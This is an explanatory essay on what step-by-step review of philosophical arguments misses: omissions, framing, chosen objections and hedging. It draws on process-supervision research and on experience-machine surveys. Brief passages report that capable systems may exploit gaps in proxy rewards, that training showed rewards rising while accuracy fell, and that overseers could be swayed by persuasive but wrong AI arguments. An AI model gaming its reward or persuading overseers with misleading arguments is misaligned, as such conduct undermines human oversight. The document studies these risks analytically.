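# Framing, omissions, chosen objections and hedging: what step-by-step review of philosophical arguments misses

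## What does step-by-step review of a philosophical argument check?

Step-by-step review checks an argument by judging its steps one at a time. Each step is a premise or an inference. Given the earlier steps, the reviewer judges whether a premise deserves acceptance or whether an inference follows. Philosophers and journal referees have long read arguments in roughly this way. More recently, AI developers have used the procedure to train models, rewarding them for each step that a reviewer approves. The author and the reviewer can each be a person or an AI system.

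Step-by-step review is good at finding false premises and invalid inferences. But some faults of philosophical writing aren't in any single step, so a careful reviewer can approve every line of an argument that has them.

### Judging answers and judging steps

A trainer can give feedback in two ways to a model that writes out its reasoning. Under outcome supervision, the trainer looks only at the final answer. If the correct answer is 14 and the model wrote 14, the model gets the reward, even if two mistakes in the working cancelled out. Under process supervision, the trainer gives feedback on every step, so a solution with a mistake in line six loses credit at that line.

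In practice a second model, the reward model, usually stands in for the human judge. It learns from examples of human verdicts and then scores new work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained such a model at OpenAI on labels from paid workers, who read solutions to mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress. Every other step was negative, and the labellers stopped at the first one. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule because it made the comparison with outcome supervision more straightforward and kept the labelling cost of the two methods similar. Without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

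From these labels the reward model learned to estimate, for each step, the probability that the step is correct. Comparing whole solutions requires a single number, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first step is correct, and so on for the later steps. A solution with five steps at 0.95 each scores 0.77, and one with ten such steps scores 0.60, so the rule is slightly biased against long solutions.

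The product of the step scores is the probability that every step is correct only if each score is conditional, so p₄ must be the chance that step 4 is right given that steps 1 to 3 are. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) say in *Linking Process to Outcome* that most step-level reward models do not estimate this quantity. Such models may take the earlier steps as input, but they are trained to treat each step as a separate classification problem. Another way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, on the view that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, use only the last step's score, because recent experiments found that it picks better solutions.

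### The mathematics result of 2023

The experiment that made process supervision widely known used MATH, a collection of competition problems for secondary-school students. Lightman and colleagues gathered about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They then had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and tested how often different selection methods picked a solution with the right final answer. A reward model trained on the step labels did so for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The step-trained model's advantage grew with the number of candidate solutions.

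The training sets behind those figures differed in size and selection, so the comparison was confounded. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical training solutions and replaced the human labellers with the large reward model. On recent examination questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the answer-trained model scored 63.8%. Uesato and colleagues had found no such gap in 2022 on primary-school arithmetic problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two findings to the amount of step feedback.

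OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claims that process supervision has a safety benefit, in that it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse. It acknowledges that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

That concession should be taken seriously because the experiment relied heavily on the answer key, even for the method that supposedly did without it. The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so they knew in advance that each contained a mistake the model had missed. The labellers could see the correct final answer while they judged the steps. The researchers also used the final answers to decide which reward model was better.

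Even so, the reward model accepted some bad steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end with the same contents. The model accepted the solution's claim that there are five ways to swap balls of the same colour because there are five colours. But once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, he has two of that colour and can return either, so there are ten ways. The solution never mentions the second ball, and its claim seems correct until a reader thinks of it. In mathematics, the mistake can be found by checking the answer key, since the solution gives 1/6 and the right answer is 1/3.

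Step-level reward models are still used in 2026 to supplement checks on final answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies the supply of reliable step labels as their central difficulty. Models now write many of these labels. Rizvi and colleagues, for example, use a language model to compare each step with a reference solution. The reward models still make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues observed training in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

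### Why the method appeals for philosophy

Philosophy has no answer key, so outcome supervision has nothing to compare a model's conclusion with. For example, nobody can look up whether anything besides experience matters to a person's well-being, and no future event will settle it. A trainer could instead reward the model whenever a reader finds its conclusion convincing. But confident prose and examples chosen to favor the conclusion also persuade readers, so this reward does not favor good reasons over them.

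Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) made an early and influential case for judging steps rather than outcomes. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, argued that process supervision suits tasks where outcomes arrive too late or never, including theoretical research. It also argued that any stand-in for a good outcome leaves a gap between what seems good and what is good, and that a capable enough system will eventually exploit this gap. People already trust some conclusions solely because of the process that produced them. For example, archaeologists date the oldest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them, with no independent record to check the date against.

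Step-by-step review is attractive in philosophy because a reviewer can judge whether an inference is valid without holding any opinion on the conclusion. Two reviewers who disagree about well-being may still agree that the author has used "value" in two senses. Keeping one premise in mind also takes far less effort than weighing a forty-page paper.

However, Ought said the task has to divide into short pieces that are meaningful independently of each other, and called this the fundamental problem in building such systems. Its example of a good process, a review of the medical literature on iron supplements, starts by clarifying the question and searching for candidate papers before judging studies. Someone supervising that whole process can see how the question is chosen and the search is done, but a reviewer who receives a finished philosophical argument sees only the numbered steps, not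 how well the author did the earlier work.

The hope also rests on the assumption that judging is easier than producing. Jan Leike, a co-author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, defends this as a general rule in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He gives the examples of spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers who can choose a smartphone they could never build. He allows exceptions, and has suggested that philosophy may be one. In a comment on his December 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, he wrote that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy than in technical research, and "I'm not sure that it's always easier than generation". He imagined an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very difficult to refute, and thought it would be much harder to produce the same effect with claims about mathematics,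 algorithms or data.

Leike did not think this would ruin his plans, because he expected safety work to require solving only a few new philosophical problems. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, replied that even a few could be a big problem. One of his main worries was that a project could appear to work while its overseers were being persuaded by wrong arguments.

Step review is meant to spare the reviewer from judging a whole document such as Leike's manifesto. That helps if the difficulty comes from length, but it doesn't solve the problem if the individual steps are also hard to judge, and there is reason to think that some of them are. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by whether a number improves. Experiments and proofs can settle a good deal in what he calls normal science,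 which for him includes mathematics. In conceptual research, evaluators can't depend mainly on empirical feedback or formal methods and have to rely on "just thinking about it". One of his standard examples is philosophy, which he thinks has a much weaker record of consensus and clear progress than the sciences.

Splitting a conceptual argument into steps makes only some of the steps testable. A logician can check a deduction, and a survey can show what people say they would choose. Other steps remain as conceptual as the whole argument. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* observes that when a philosopher extends a familiar concept to an unfamiliar case, even the standards for applying it consistently can be open to dispute.

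The cheaper ways of producing step labels also don't help much here. One common technique has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Another compares the step with a reference solution, as Rizvi and colleagues do. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is seldom clear-cut for AI agents acting in the world, so developers estimate it from eventual outcomes. These methods need a known answer, a reference solution or an observable outcome, and a disputed philosophical question has none of these. The labels therefore have to come from somebody's judgment of each step, with no final answer to correct that judgment.

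### Nozick's experience machine in five steps

The American philosopher Robert Nozick presented a well-known argument about well-being in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they liked. They would seem to themselves to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while in fact they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Would they plug in for life? His target was the view that nothing matters to how well a life goes except how it feels from the inside; hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is the best-known version. Reconstructed a little more tidily than Nozick wrote it, the argument has five steps:

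1. If only experience mattered to well-being, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that gives the best experiences.
2. Most people would refuse.
3. The best explanation is that they value contact with reality.
4. What people value on reflection is evidence of what is good for them.
5. So something besides experience matters.

At step 1, the reviewer checks whether the consequence follows from the "if" clause. It does not quite follow, because a parent might refuse the machine for her children's sake even if experience were all that mattered to her own well-being. The reviewer would ask the author to write "no self-interested reason". With that change, the step is close to true by definition, provided that the machine works as described.

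Step 2 is a prediction about behaviour, so the reviewer asks for evidence. It is the only one of the five steps that a survey could directly support or undermine. The reviewer would want to know who answered the survey, and whether they understood that the machine never fails and that they would not remember plugging in.

In step 3 the author infers a cause from an effect, so the reviewer asks whether a wish for contact with reality would lead people to refuse, and whether something else explains the refusals better. Fear of a breakdown is an obvious rival explanation, but the author can set it aside if respondents accepted the terms of the story. The reviewer can compare only the explanations that the author mentions or that the reviewer thinks of.

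Step 4 links what people want to what benefits them, and no experiment tests that link. People sometimes value things that do them no good, such as the success of a cause that is ruining them. But step 4 requires only that valuing something be evidence that it benefits the person, which is modest enough for many philosophers to accept. The reviewer should still check that the refusals in step 2 were considered, because step 4 is about what people value "on reflection".

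At step 5, the reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. Steps 3 and 4 together give evidence that contact with reality is good for people, and contact with reality is something other than experience. Since this evidence isn't proof, a strict reviewer would add "probably" to the conclusion and then approve it.

Suppose the reviewer gives the five steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95. The product is about 0.61 and the minimum is 0.85. The last step's score is 0.95, which is a sensible overall score only if the reviewer's final judgment already takes the earlier doubts into account. In one experiment, Lightman and colleagues counted a step as wrong when their model gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and all five steps pass by that standard. They also found that choosing between the product and the minimum changed the result by less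 than one percentage point, but they were ranking rival solutions to the same problem. A reader of Nozick is deciding how far to believe a single argument, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.95 matters much more.

Whichever rule the reviewer prefers, every number in it comes from a sentence the author chose to write. The review can therefore miss four failures. The author may have framed the question, before step 1, in a way that favours one answer. The text may omit a consideration that would change a careful reader's confidence in step 5. The author may reply to convenient objections and leave the most damaging ones unanswered. The conclusion may also be so heavily qualified that no discovery could count against it, as with the claim that something besides experience may in some sense matter to some people.

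## Why can an argument mislead when every step is sound?

A reviewer can check a deductive argument from the author's sentences alone, because if the premises are true and every inference is valid, the conclusion is true, whatever the author left out. Most philosophical arguments give weaker support. Their premises can all be true, and can all count in favour of the conclusion, while some further fact makes the conclusion unlikely. A reviewer can therefore be right to approve every step of such an argument and still not know how far to believe the conclusion, because that also depends on facts the author may not have mentioned.

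### Proofs and defeasible arguments

Philosopher of science Carl Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) illustrated the difference with a crystal and a patient. All sodium salts turn a flame yellow, and this crystal is a sodium salt, so it will turn the flame yellow. If the flame turns green instead, one of the premises must be false. Either the crystal is some other salt or the generalisation has exceptions.

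Logicians call this property of deduction monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives it as a rule:

If Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p.

If the premises in the set Γ entail p, they still entail p when any further premises Δ are added. New information can therefore overturn a valid argument only by showing that a premise is false, so a reviewer of such an argument is right to judge the premises one at a time.

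In an example from Hempel, John Jones has a streptococcus infection and has taken penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin, so Jones will almost certainly recover quickly. Suppose a laboratory then reports that his strain resists the drug. Both premises are still true, but they no longer give a good reason to expect a quick recovery. An argument that can lose its support in this way is defeasible, and the laboratory report is a defeater.

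The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls undercutting and rebutting. Suppose a wall looks red, which is normally a good reason to think it is red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that looking red indicates being red in this case, such as a red lamp shining on the wall that would make it look red even if it were white. A rebutting defeater is a separate reason to reject the conclusion, such as the owner's remark that she painted the wall white last week.

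An author can always rewrite a defeasible argument as a deductive one. Nozick's could run: if only experience mattered to well-being, nobody would have a self-interested reason to refuse the experience machine; people do have such a reason; so experience is not all that matters to well-being. This argument is valid, and if both premises are true, nothing the author left out can make the conclusion false. But a reviewer still needs grounds for accepting the second premise, and the grounds offered are that most people would refuse and that a wish for contact with reality best explains why. This reasoning is as defeasible as before, but it now supports a premise instead of supporting the conclusion directly.

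Hempel also showed that two defeasible arguments can have true premises, follow the same pattern and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose urn 1 gives a white ball on 99% of draws, and urns 2 to 1,000 contain only black balls. Someone draws a ticket numbered from 1 to 1,000 and then takes a ball from the urn with that number. This produces a white ball less than once in a thousand runs, so on any one run the ball is almost certainly black. But on this run the ticket was number 1, so the ball is almost certainly white. A reviewer who saw only the argument for black would find no mistake in it, even though it omits the ticket number.

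Hempel's explanation was that "almost certainly" describes a relation between a conclusion and a particular set of premises, not a property of the conclusion by itself, so the two arguments about the ball do not contradict each other. The same is true of the "probably" that a strict reviewer would add to step 5 of the experience machine argument. The reviewer can check on the page whether step 5 is probable relative to steps 1 to 4, but needs more than the page to check whether it is probable given everything we know. Readers will usually take "probably" to mean "given everything we know", because they wanted to find out whether something besides experience matters.

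### The requirement of total evidence

A conclusion is probable only relative to certain premises, so we have to decide which premises to rely on. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap answered with what he called the requirement of total evidence. He wrote that when people apply inductive logic to an actual situation, "the total evidence available must be taken as basis" for judging how well it supports a hypothesis.

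People can't recite everything they know each time they draw a conclusion, and the requirement allows a shortcut. Write c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h. Let e₁ be the evidence that someone uses and e₂ all the rest. They may leave e₂ out if

c(h, e₁ and e₂) = c(h, e₁),

that is, if adding it would make no difference. Hempel gave the reason for the rule. Someone who considers only part of the evidence may arrive at a much more favourable or much less favourable view of the hypothesis, and it would not be rational to act on evidence that one knew to be selectively biased. In deduction the condition always holds. The premises of a valid argument give its conclusion a probability of 1, which remains 1 whatever anyone adds.

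Both philosophers kept the requirement separate from inductive logic. Hempel treated it as a maxim for applying that logic, and Carnap, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, assigned it to the methodology of induction. Inductive logic covers how strongly a given set of statements supports a hypothesis, but not whether those are the right statements to use. A reviewer who confirms that steps 3 and 4 support step 5 has checked the value of c(h, e₁). But the equation above also includes e₂, which is everything the author did not write down, so reviewing the steps doesn't check it.

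The word "available" raises a further difficulty. Hempel meant the evidence available to the person deciding what to believe. An author who has never heard of a serious objection can therefore meet the requirement, while an author who knows the objection and suppresses it does not. The two could write identical texts, so a reviewer with only the text can't tell which author wrote it. The effect is also the same on a reader who assumes the argument covers everything relevant.

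### One argument, three verdicts

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung developed a formal theory in which an argument's acceptability depends entirely on the other arguments present. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Dung ignored the content of the arguments and treated each as an abstract item whose "role is solely determined by its relations to other arguments".

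An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S defends it, meaning that each of its attackers is attacked by some member of S. To find what they should accept, a cautious reasoner can start with every argument that has no attackers, add the arguments that the accepted ones defend, and repeat this second step until it adds nothing new. Dung called the resulting set the grounded extension.

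A reasoner starts with argument A, that Jones will recover quickly because he has taken penicillin. Nothing attacks A, so the reasoner accepts it. The laboratory then reports that Jones's strain resists penicillin. This report, B, attacks A, and nothing attacks B, so the reasoner accepts B and drops A. Finally, the reasoner learns that the laboratory mixed up Jones's sample with another patient's. This discovery, C, attacks B. In the first round the reasoner can accept only C, because A and B both have attackers. In the second round the reasoner accepts A again, because C attacks A's only attacker. The grounded extension has gone from {A} to {B} to {A, C}.

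Because the wording of A never changed, a reviewer who checked its steps at each of the three stages would reach the same verdict every time, and at the middle stage that verdict would be a bad guide to whether Jones will recover. Finding one omission may not be enough either. Someone who discovers B and stops there is further from the truth than someone who never looked for omissions, since A's conclusion was right.

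Dung's method determines which arguments in a given set a reasoner can defend. It provides no way to find out whether the set is missing an argument.

### Ten considerations

Attacks in this framework either succeed or fail, whereas most philosophical considerations only make a conclusion somewhat more or less likely. Probability theory shows how omission works in such cases. Starting from some initial odds on a conclusion, a reader multiplies by a factor for each consideration:

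final odds = initial odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is how many times more likely the consideration is to hold if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Multiplying the r values is correct if the considerations are independent, meaning that whether we suppose the conclusion true or false, learning about one consideration does not change the probability of the others.

Suppose ten independent considerations bear on a question. Four of them double the odds and six halve them. From even odds, all ten together give 2⁴ × (½)⁶ = 16/64, or odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. An author who reports only the four favourable considerations leaves the reader with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The result for other selections varies widely:

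| Considerations in the text | Odds for the conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four favourable | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Four favourable, two unfavourable | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Four favourable, four unfavourable | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two unfavourable | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| All ten | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In every row, each item in the text is true and has its correct weight. A text with six of the ten considerations, including two against its own conclusion, looks fairly balanced but still leaves the reader at 80%. A text with only two of them leads to exactly the right answer, because the eight missing ones cancel out. The number of omissions is therefore a poor guide to how misleading a text is. The effect of each omission depends on what else is missing, so the requirement of total evidence has to apply to all the considerations together.

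Step scores can even rank the worse text higher. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of each item and multiplies the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics. The text that reports four considerations scores 0.96 and the text that reports all ten scores 0.90, even though the first leaves its readers 74 percentage points away from the right answer.

The example is easier for step review than many real cases because its considerations are independent. Suppose instead that one of the missing considerations is that two of the favourable ones are the same point in different words. The reviewer would then have approved a step that assigned the wrong weight, and could not have detected the error from the written argument alone.

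A wary reader could correct for the author's selection if she knew that there were ten considerations of equal strength, and that this author always reports every favourable one and nothing else. She could then infer that the other six were unfavourable and arrive at 20% without knowing what they were. But she can't learn from the steps how strong the considerations are, how the author chose among them or how many there are, which nobody knows for a disputed philosophical question.

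### What a reviewer cannot certify

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about reviewers in this position. It studies language models that write answer keys and tests for other systems. An answer key can include an unacceptable answer or omit an acceptable one, and the paper shows that these two mistakes are not equally easy to catch in review.

The setup starts with a pool of candidate answers, some of which are acceptable. The author has written a list that should contain all the acceptable ones. The reviewer can name any candidate and ask a perfect judge whether it is acceptable. However, the reviewer can ask fewer questions than there are unlisted candidates, and has no outside guarantee of how many acceptable answers exist or what range they cover.

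Under these conditions, the reviewer can easily find wrong inclusions by asking about each item on the list, because the judge identifies every one that doesn't belong. Omissions are harder to find. Suppose there are 100 candidates and four are on the list. The reviewer asks about 95 of the other 96, and the judge rejects them all. These replies would be the same whether or not the last candidate is acceptable, so they can't show whether the list is complete. The reviewer could find out only by naming the last candidate, and finding acceptable answers to name was the author's job.

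One of their examples uses WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. A model had to list every word for "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies". WordNet has three: archetype, original and pilot. The model listed the first two and several wrong words, including "copy", but not "pilot". A reviewer going through the list can check whether "copy" has this meaning and strike it out, but nothing on the list leads to "pilot".

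The proof applies to a philosophical argument if the candidates are all the points anyone could raise about the question and the list is the considerations in the text. Philosophers are worse off than the reviewer in the proof, because they have no perfect judge of relevance and no finite pool of candidates to work through. The proof requires only one relevant point that the reviewer might not think of.

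Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may notice an omission even though they can't rule omissions out. Reviewers in the team's experiments did suggest missing items, with mixed success. If reviewers had an outside guarantee that there were, say, ten acceptable answers, they would know that a list of eight was incomplete, but someone would still have to find the other two. Reviewers who suggest additions may also suggest things that don't belong.

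The result applies to people as much as to models, and hardly any inquiry meets the standard of certification. A reviewer who has tried 95 of the 96 remaining candidates without success has good reason to think the list is nearly complete, even without a certificate. But that reason comes entirely from searching among points the author did not list, which a reviewer who has read only the listed points, however carefully, has not done.

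Repeated review doesn't fill gaps if it only removes mistakes. Each round of removing wrong answers from a list can raise the share of listed answers that are acceptable, but the share of all acceptable answers that appear on the list stays the same. Similarly, a philosophical draft that has been through several rounds of step review may have fewer bad steps but the same gaps. A reader who knows how much review it received could easily think it is more complete than it is.

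### Adding a step for completeness

A natural reply is that the author can add the step "There are no other relevant considerations." If the argument omits a relevant consideration, that step is false, and a reviewer who judges every step correctly will reject the argument.

People do rely on such assumptions in other settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes databases in which, if no flight is listed for a given time, none leaves then. In a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe, readers assume that there is no bridge, because the puzzle would have included one. People who don't know of any sister can normally conclude that they have none, because they would know if they did.

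In each case, we have a reason to expect the information to be complete. The airline decides which flights run, puzzle setters follow a convention, and people usually know their own families. An author who says "I would know if there were a strong objection" needs a similar reason. A philosopher who has spent years on a much-discussed question has one, to some extent. The claim has little support when the question is new, or when a model has just produced an argument nobody has seen before. Laws of nature that have exceptions raise a related problem, according to the encyclopedia. Nobody can write all the exceptions into the law, partly because we have not met some of them and may be unable to imagine them.

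The added step is also hard to state in a form that the reviewer could approve. Read strictly, it is false of practically every argument, because the author always leaves out some minor point. The author could weaken it to "no other consideration would noticeably change the probability of the conclusion", which is Carnap's condition for leaving evidence out, except that it allows small changes. But to verify this directly, the reviewer would have to know how probable the conclusion is given all the considerations, and a reviewer who knew that would not need the argument.

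Steps 1 to 4 of the experience machine argument don't help the reviewer judge this extra step, because they concern machines, refusals and values, not how thoroughly the author searched. The earlier illustrative scores for the five steps multiplied to about 0.61. If the reviewer gives the completeness step 0.95 because nothing seems to be missing, the total becomes 0.58. If the reviewer gives it 0.5, the total falls to 0.30. Choosing this score matters more than any other judgment in the review, and reading the five steps more carefully won't help the reviewer choose it.

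The author could support the added step by stating which books and objections were considered and concluding that nothing important is missing. This helps because a reviewer can check whether the search took place. But "I searched and found nothing, so there is probably nothing" is another defeasible argument, and it would lose much of its force if the author had read only people who agreed with the conclusion and did not mention this. A further step to cover omissions from the account of the search would raise the same problem. The completeness step therefore gives the reviewer a place to record doubt, but reducing that doubt requires work outside the argument.

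### Omissions that a step gives a reason to look for

A step reviewer can still catch some omissions, because the wording of a step can make it reasonable to ask about what is missing. In step 3 of the experience machine argument, the author claims to have the *best* explanation of the refusals. This implies that no alternative is better, so the reviewer can fairly ask about alternatives the author hasn't considered, such as disgust at the thought of floating in a tank.

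Other wordings have the same effect. A claim about all cases gives the reviewer a reason to look for a counterexample, and a claim that there are only two options gives a reason to look for a third. Reviewers can often find undercutting defeaters for the same reason. These defeaters concern the connection between one step and the next, so a reviewer judging that connection can ask what might undermine it.

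A reviewer who has a reason to look for other explanations may still not find them, since the proof by Chen and colleagues also applies to lists of explanations. An author can also remove that reason by making a more modest claim. "One plausible explanation is that they value contact with reality" is easier to approve than step 3, and it can be true even if there are several better explanations. An alert reviewer should then object at step 5, because a merely plausible explanation supports the conclusion much less, but this requires remembering how weak the earlier claim was.

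Rebutting defeaters are harder for a step reviewer to find, because they bear on the conclusion without disputing anything the author said in support of it. A defender of the view that only experience matters might begin with things people usually include in a good life, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, most of which normally bring pleasure or relieve pain. The defender can explain the whole list with one principle, while someone who thinks several things matter has to explain separately why each belongs on it. The defender might add that it is hard to see how a fact that never affects someone's experience could benefit her. If a novelist dies thinking her book a failure and it becomes a classic a century later, it seems odd to say that her life has gone better.

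Philosophers who reject the experience-only view have replies to both points. The points still carry some weight, but neither shows a fault in Nozick's steps, and someone could accept both and still approve steps 1 to 4. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and the machine argument, properly weighed, triples the odds that something besides experience matters, which takes her to 75%. If each of the two missing points then halves the odds, she ends at 43% and leans toward the experience-only view. To find those points, a reviewer would have to put the five steps aside and ask what else bears on whether experience is all that matters.

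## How can the way a question is put decide the answer?

Before writing step 1, an author chooses which question to ask, which concepts to ask it in, which answers to compare, which answer stands if the argument fails, and which cases to test the answers on. These choices make up the frame of the argument. None of them is a premise or an inference, so a step reviewer doesn't score them. Even a reviewer who sets the steps aside to look for omissions usually keeps the frame, because they ask what else bears on the author's question.

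### Five choices before step 1

The choice of concepts affects which facts seem relevant. On the subject of free will, someone who asks whether a thief could have done otherwise will write about the laws of physics, and someone who asks whether the thief acted for his own reasons will write about psychology.

The author also decides which rival answers to compare. The argument that living things must have had a designer looks strong if blind chance is the only alternative, but much weaker if natural selection is also considered.

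Many philosophical disputes end in something close to a draw. The outcome then depends on the default answer and on which side has the burden of proof, since that side loses if nobody proves anything. A sceptic about the external world, for example, wins a draw if belief in that world needs proof but loses if doubt needs a reason.

The choice of test case can also favour one side. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, looks attractive in a case about famine relief and appalling in a case about a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others.

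Finally, a question can presuppose something that the argument never states. "What is the purpose of human life?" assumes there is one, and so does every direct answer.

Nozick's question about the experience machine involves all five choices. He sets contact with reality against pleasant experience, offers two options, and uses a single case with a tank and electrodes. He also presupposes that the reader now lives outside the machine. This makes reality the default, because a reader who does nothing stays there.

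Describing the same events differently can change how people judge them. In a famous example from 1970, Bernard Williams imagined a procedure that gives each of two people the other's memories and character. Described this way, the two people seem to swap bodies. But suppose you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that before then you will lose your memories and acquire another person's. Williams expected you to still fear the torture, as if you would stay with your body. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* treats such pairs of descriptions as the best reason to suspect bias in this part of philosophy, though it adds that the suspicion depends on whether people really do make incompatible judgments about them.

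### Leaving the machine

Adam Kolber turned Nozick's question round in 1994, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. He asked whether readers would get off a machine to which they were already connected. Felipe De Brigard later put a version of this question to students, and published the results in 2010 under the title *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*

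In De Brigard's story, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. The McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the next part, in which the machine's operators apologise for connecting you by mistake, in place of someone else, and offer you a choice. You can go back to your real life, or you can stay, in which case they will remove your memory of the conversation.

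De Brigard wrote three versions, which differed in what the man told respondents about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results from his respondents, undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. When the man said nothing about real life, 54% chose to return to it. The share was 13% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

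If people cared greatly about contact with reality, a clear majority should have chosen to leave when they knew nothing bad about the real world. If they cared only about pleasant experience, nearly everyone should have left for Monaco. De Brigard's explanation was that people prefer the life they already have, real or not. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard also names risk aversion as an influence.

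This challenges step 3 of the experience machine argument, the claim that a wish for contact with reality best explains why people refuse to plug in. In Nozick's story, staying in reality and keeping one's present life are the same option, so a refusal can't show which of them people want. Someone reviewing the argument step by step might think of the rival explanation, but a survey that used only Nozick's question couldn't test it.

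The experiment was small, though. Dan Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports a sample of 24 students for each version, so the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. De Brigard also didn't ask any of his students Nozick's original question. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put that question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the usual large majority for reality with De Brigard's 13%, but doesn't mention that those students were told they would wake up in prison. It is fairer to compare Weijers's 84% with the 54% from the version that says nothing about real life. The gap is still large, but some of it may come from differences between the two groups of students.

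### What the later surveys changed

Reversing the question doesn't remove status quo bias. Richard Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's stories, so the bias favours the machine. Rowland also suggests that the results may arise because people value both reality and pleasure, but value pleasure more. They would then stay in the machine to avoid prison but find the choice harder when the alternative was a life of luxury.

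Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. In Nozick's story your friends can plug in too, so leaving and plugging in differ in more than their starting point. Smith surveyed a broader group of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start again in reality, and about 71% chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard had found 59% in a similar version, which told students that life outside was not at all like the life they had known. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have inflated De Brigard's effect, but thinks some status quo bias would remain.

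Weijers tried to write a question with no status quo. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Respondents say which would be best for him, ignoring the effect on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original question.

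Weijers broke down this gap of about 40 points by testing versions in between. Removing distractions from Nozick's story, such as doubts about the machine, accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past life between the two settings for the last 12. The split also made a 12-point difference in an earlier run with slightly different wording. On these figures, the status quo matters but explains less than a third of the change.

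Rowland then changed the case so that life in the machine would be exactly as happy as life outside it. He also removed any way of choosing by doing nothing, since Boris would go on living only if he picked one of the two lives. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study seriously flawed because respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, as someone who thinks only experience matters would. Rowland had considered this and asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. This partly answers the objection, but people who have just had to pick a side may look for reasons to support it. Choosing reality over an equally pleasant life also doesn't show that someone rejects the view that only pleasure matters, because someone who is 95% sure of that view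 should still choose reality in case the view is wrong.

In 2018 Weijers presented two more surveys at a workshop. In one, 140 people answered a tidied version of Nozick's question, and 58% said they should stay out of the machine. In the other, 101 different people read that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and only 32% said they should stay out.

| Choice | Respondents | Chose reality | Survey |
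|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out | 79 students | 84% | Weijers |
| Leave the machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% | De Brigard |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% | De Brigard |
| Leave the machine for luxury in Monaco | 24 students | 50% | De Brigard |
| Boris's future, machine more enjoyable | About 80 students | 45% | Weijers |
| Boris's future, both lives equally happy | 81 people online | 90% | Rowland |
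| Enter a machine, tidied story | 140 people online | 58% | Weijers |
| Enter a machine, family already in theirs | 101 people online | 32% | Weijers |

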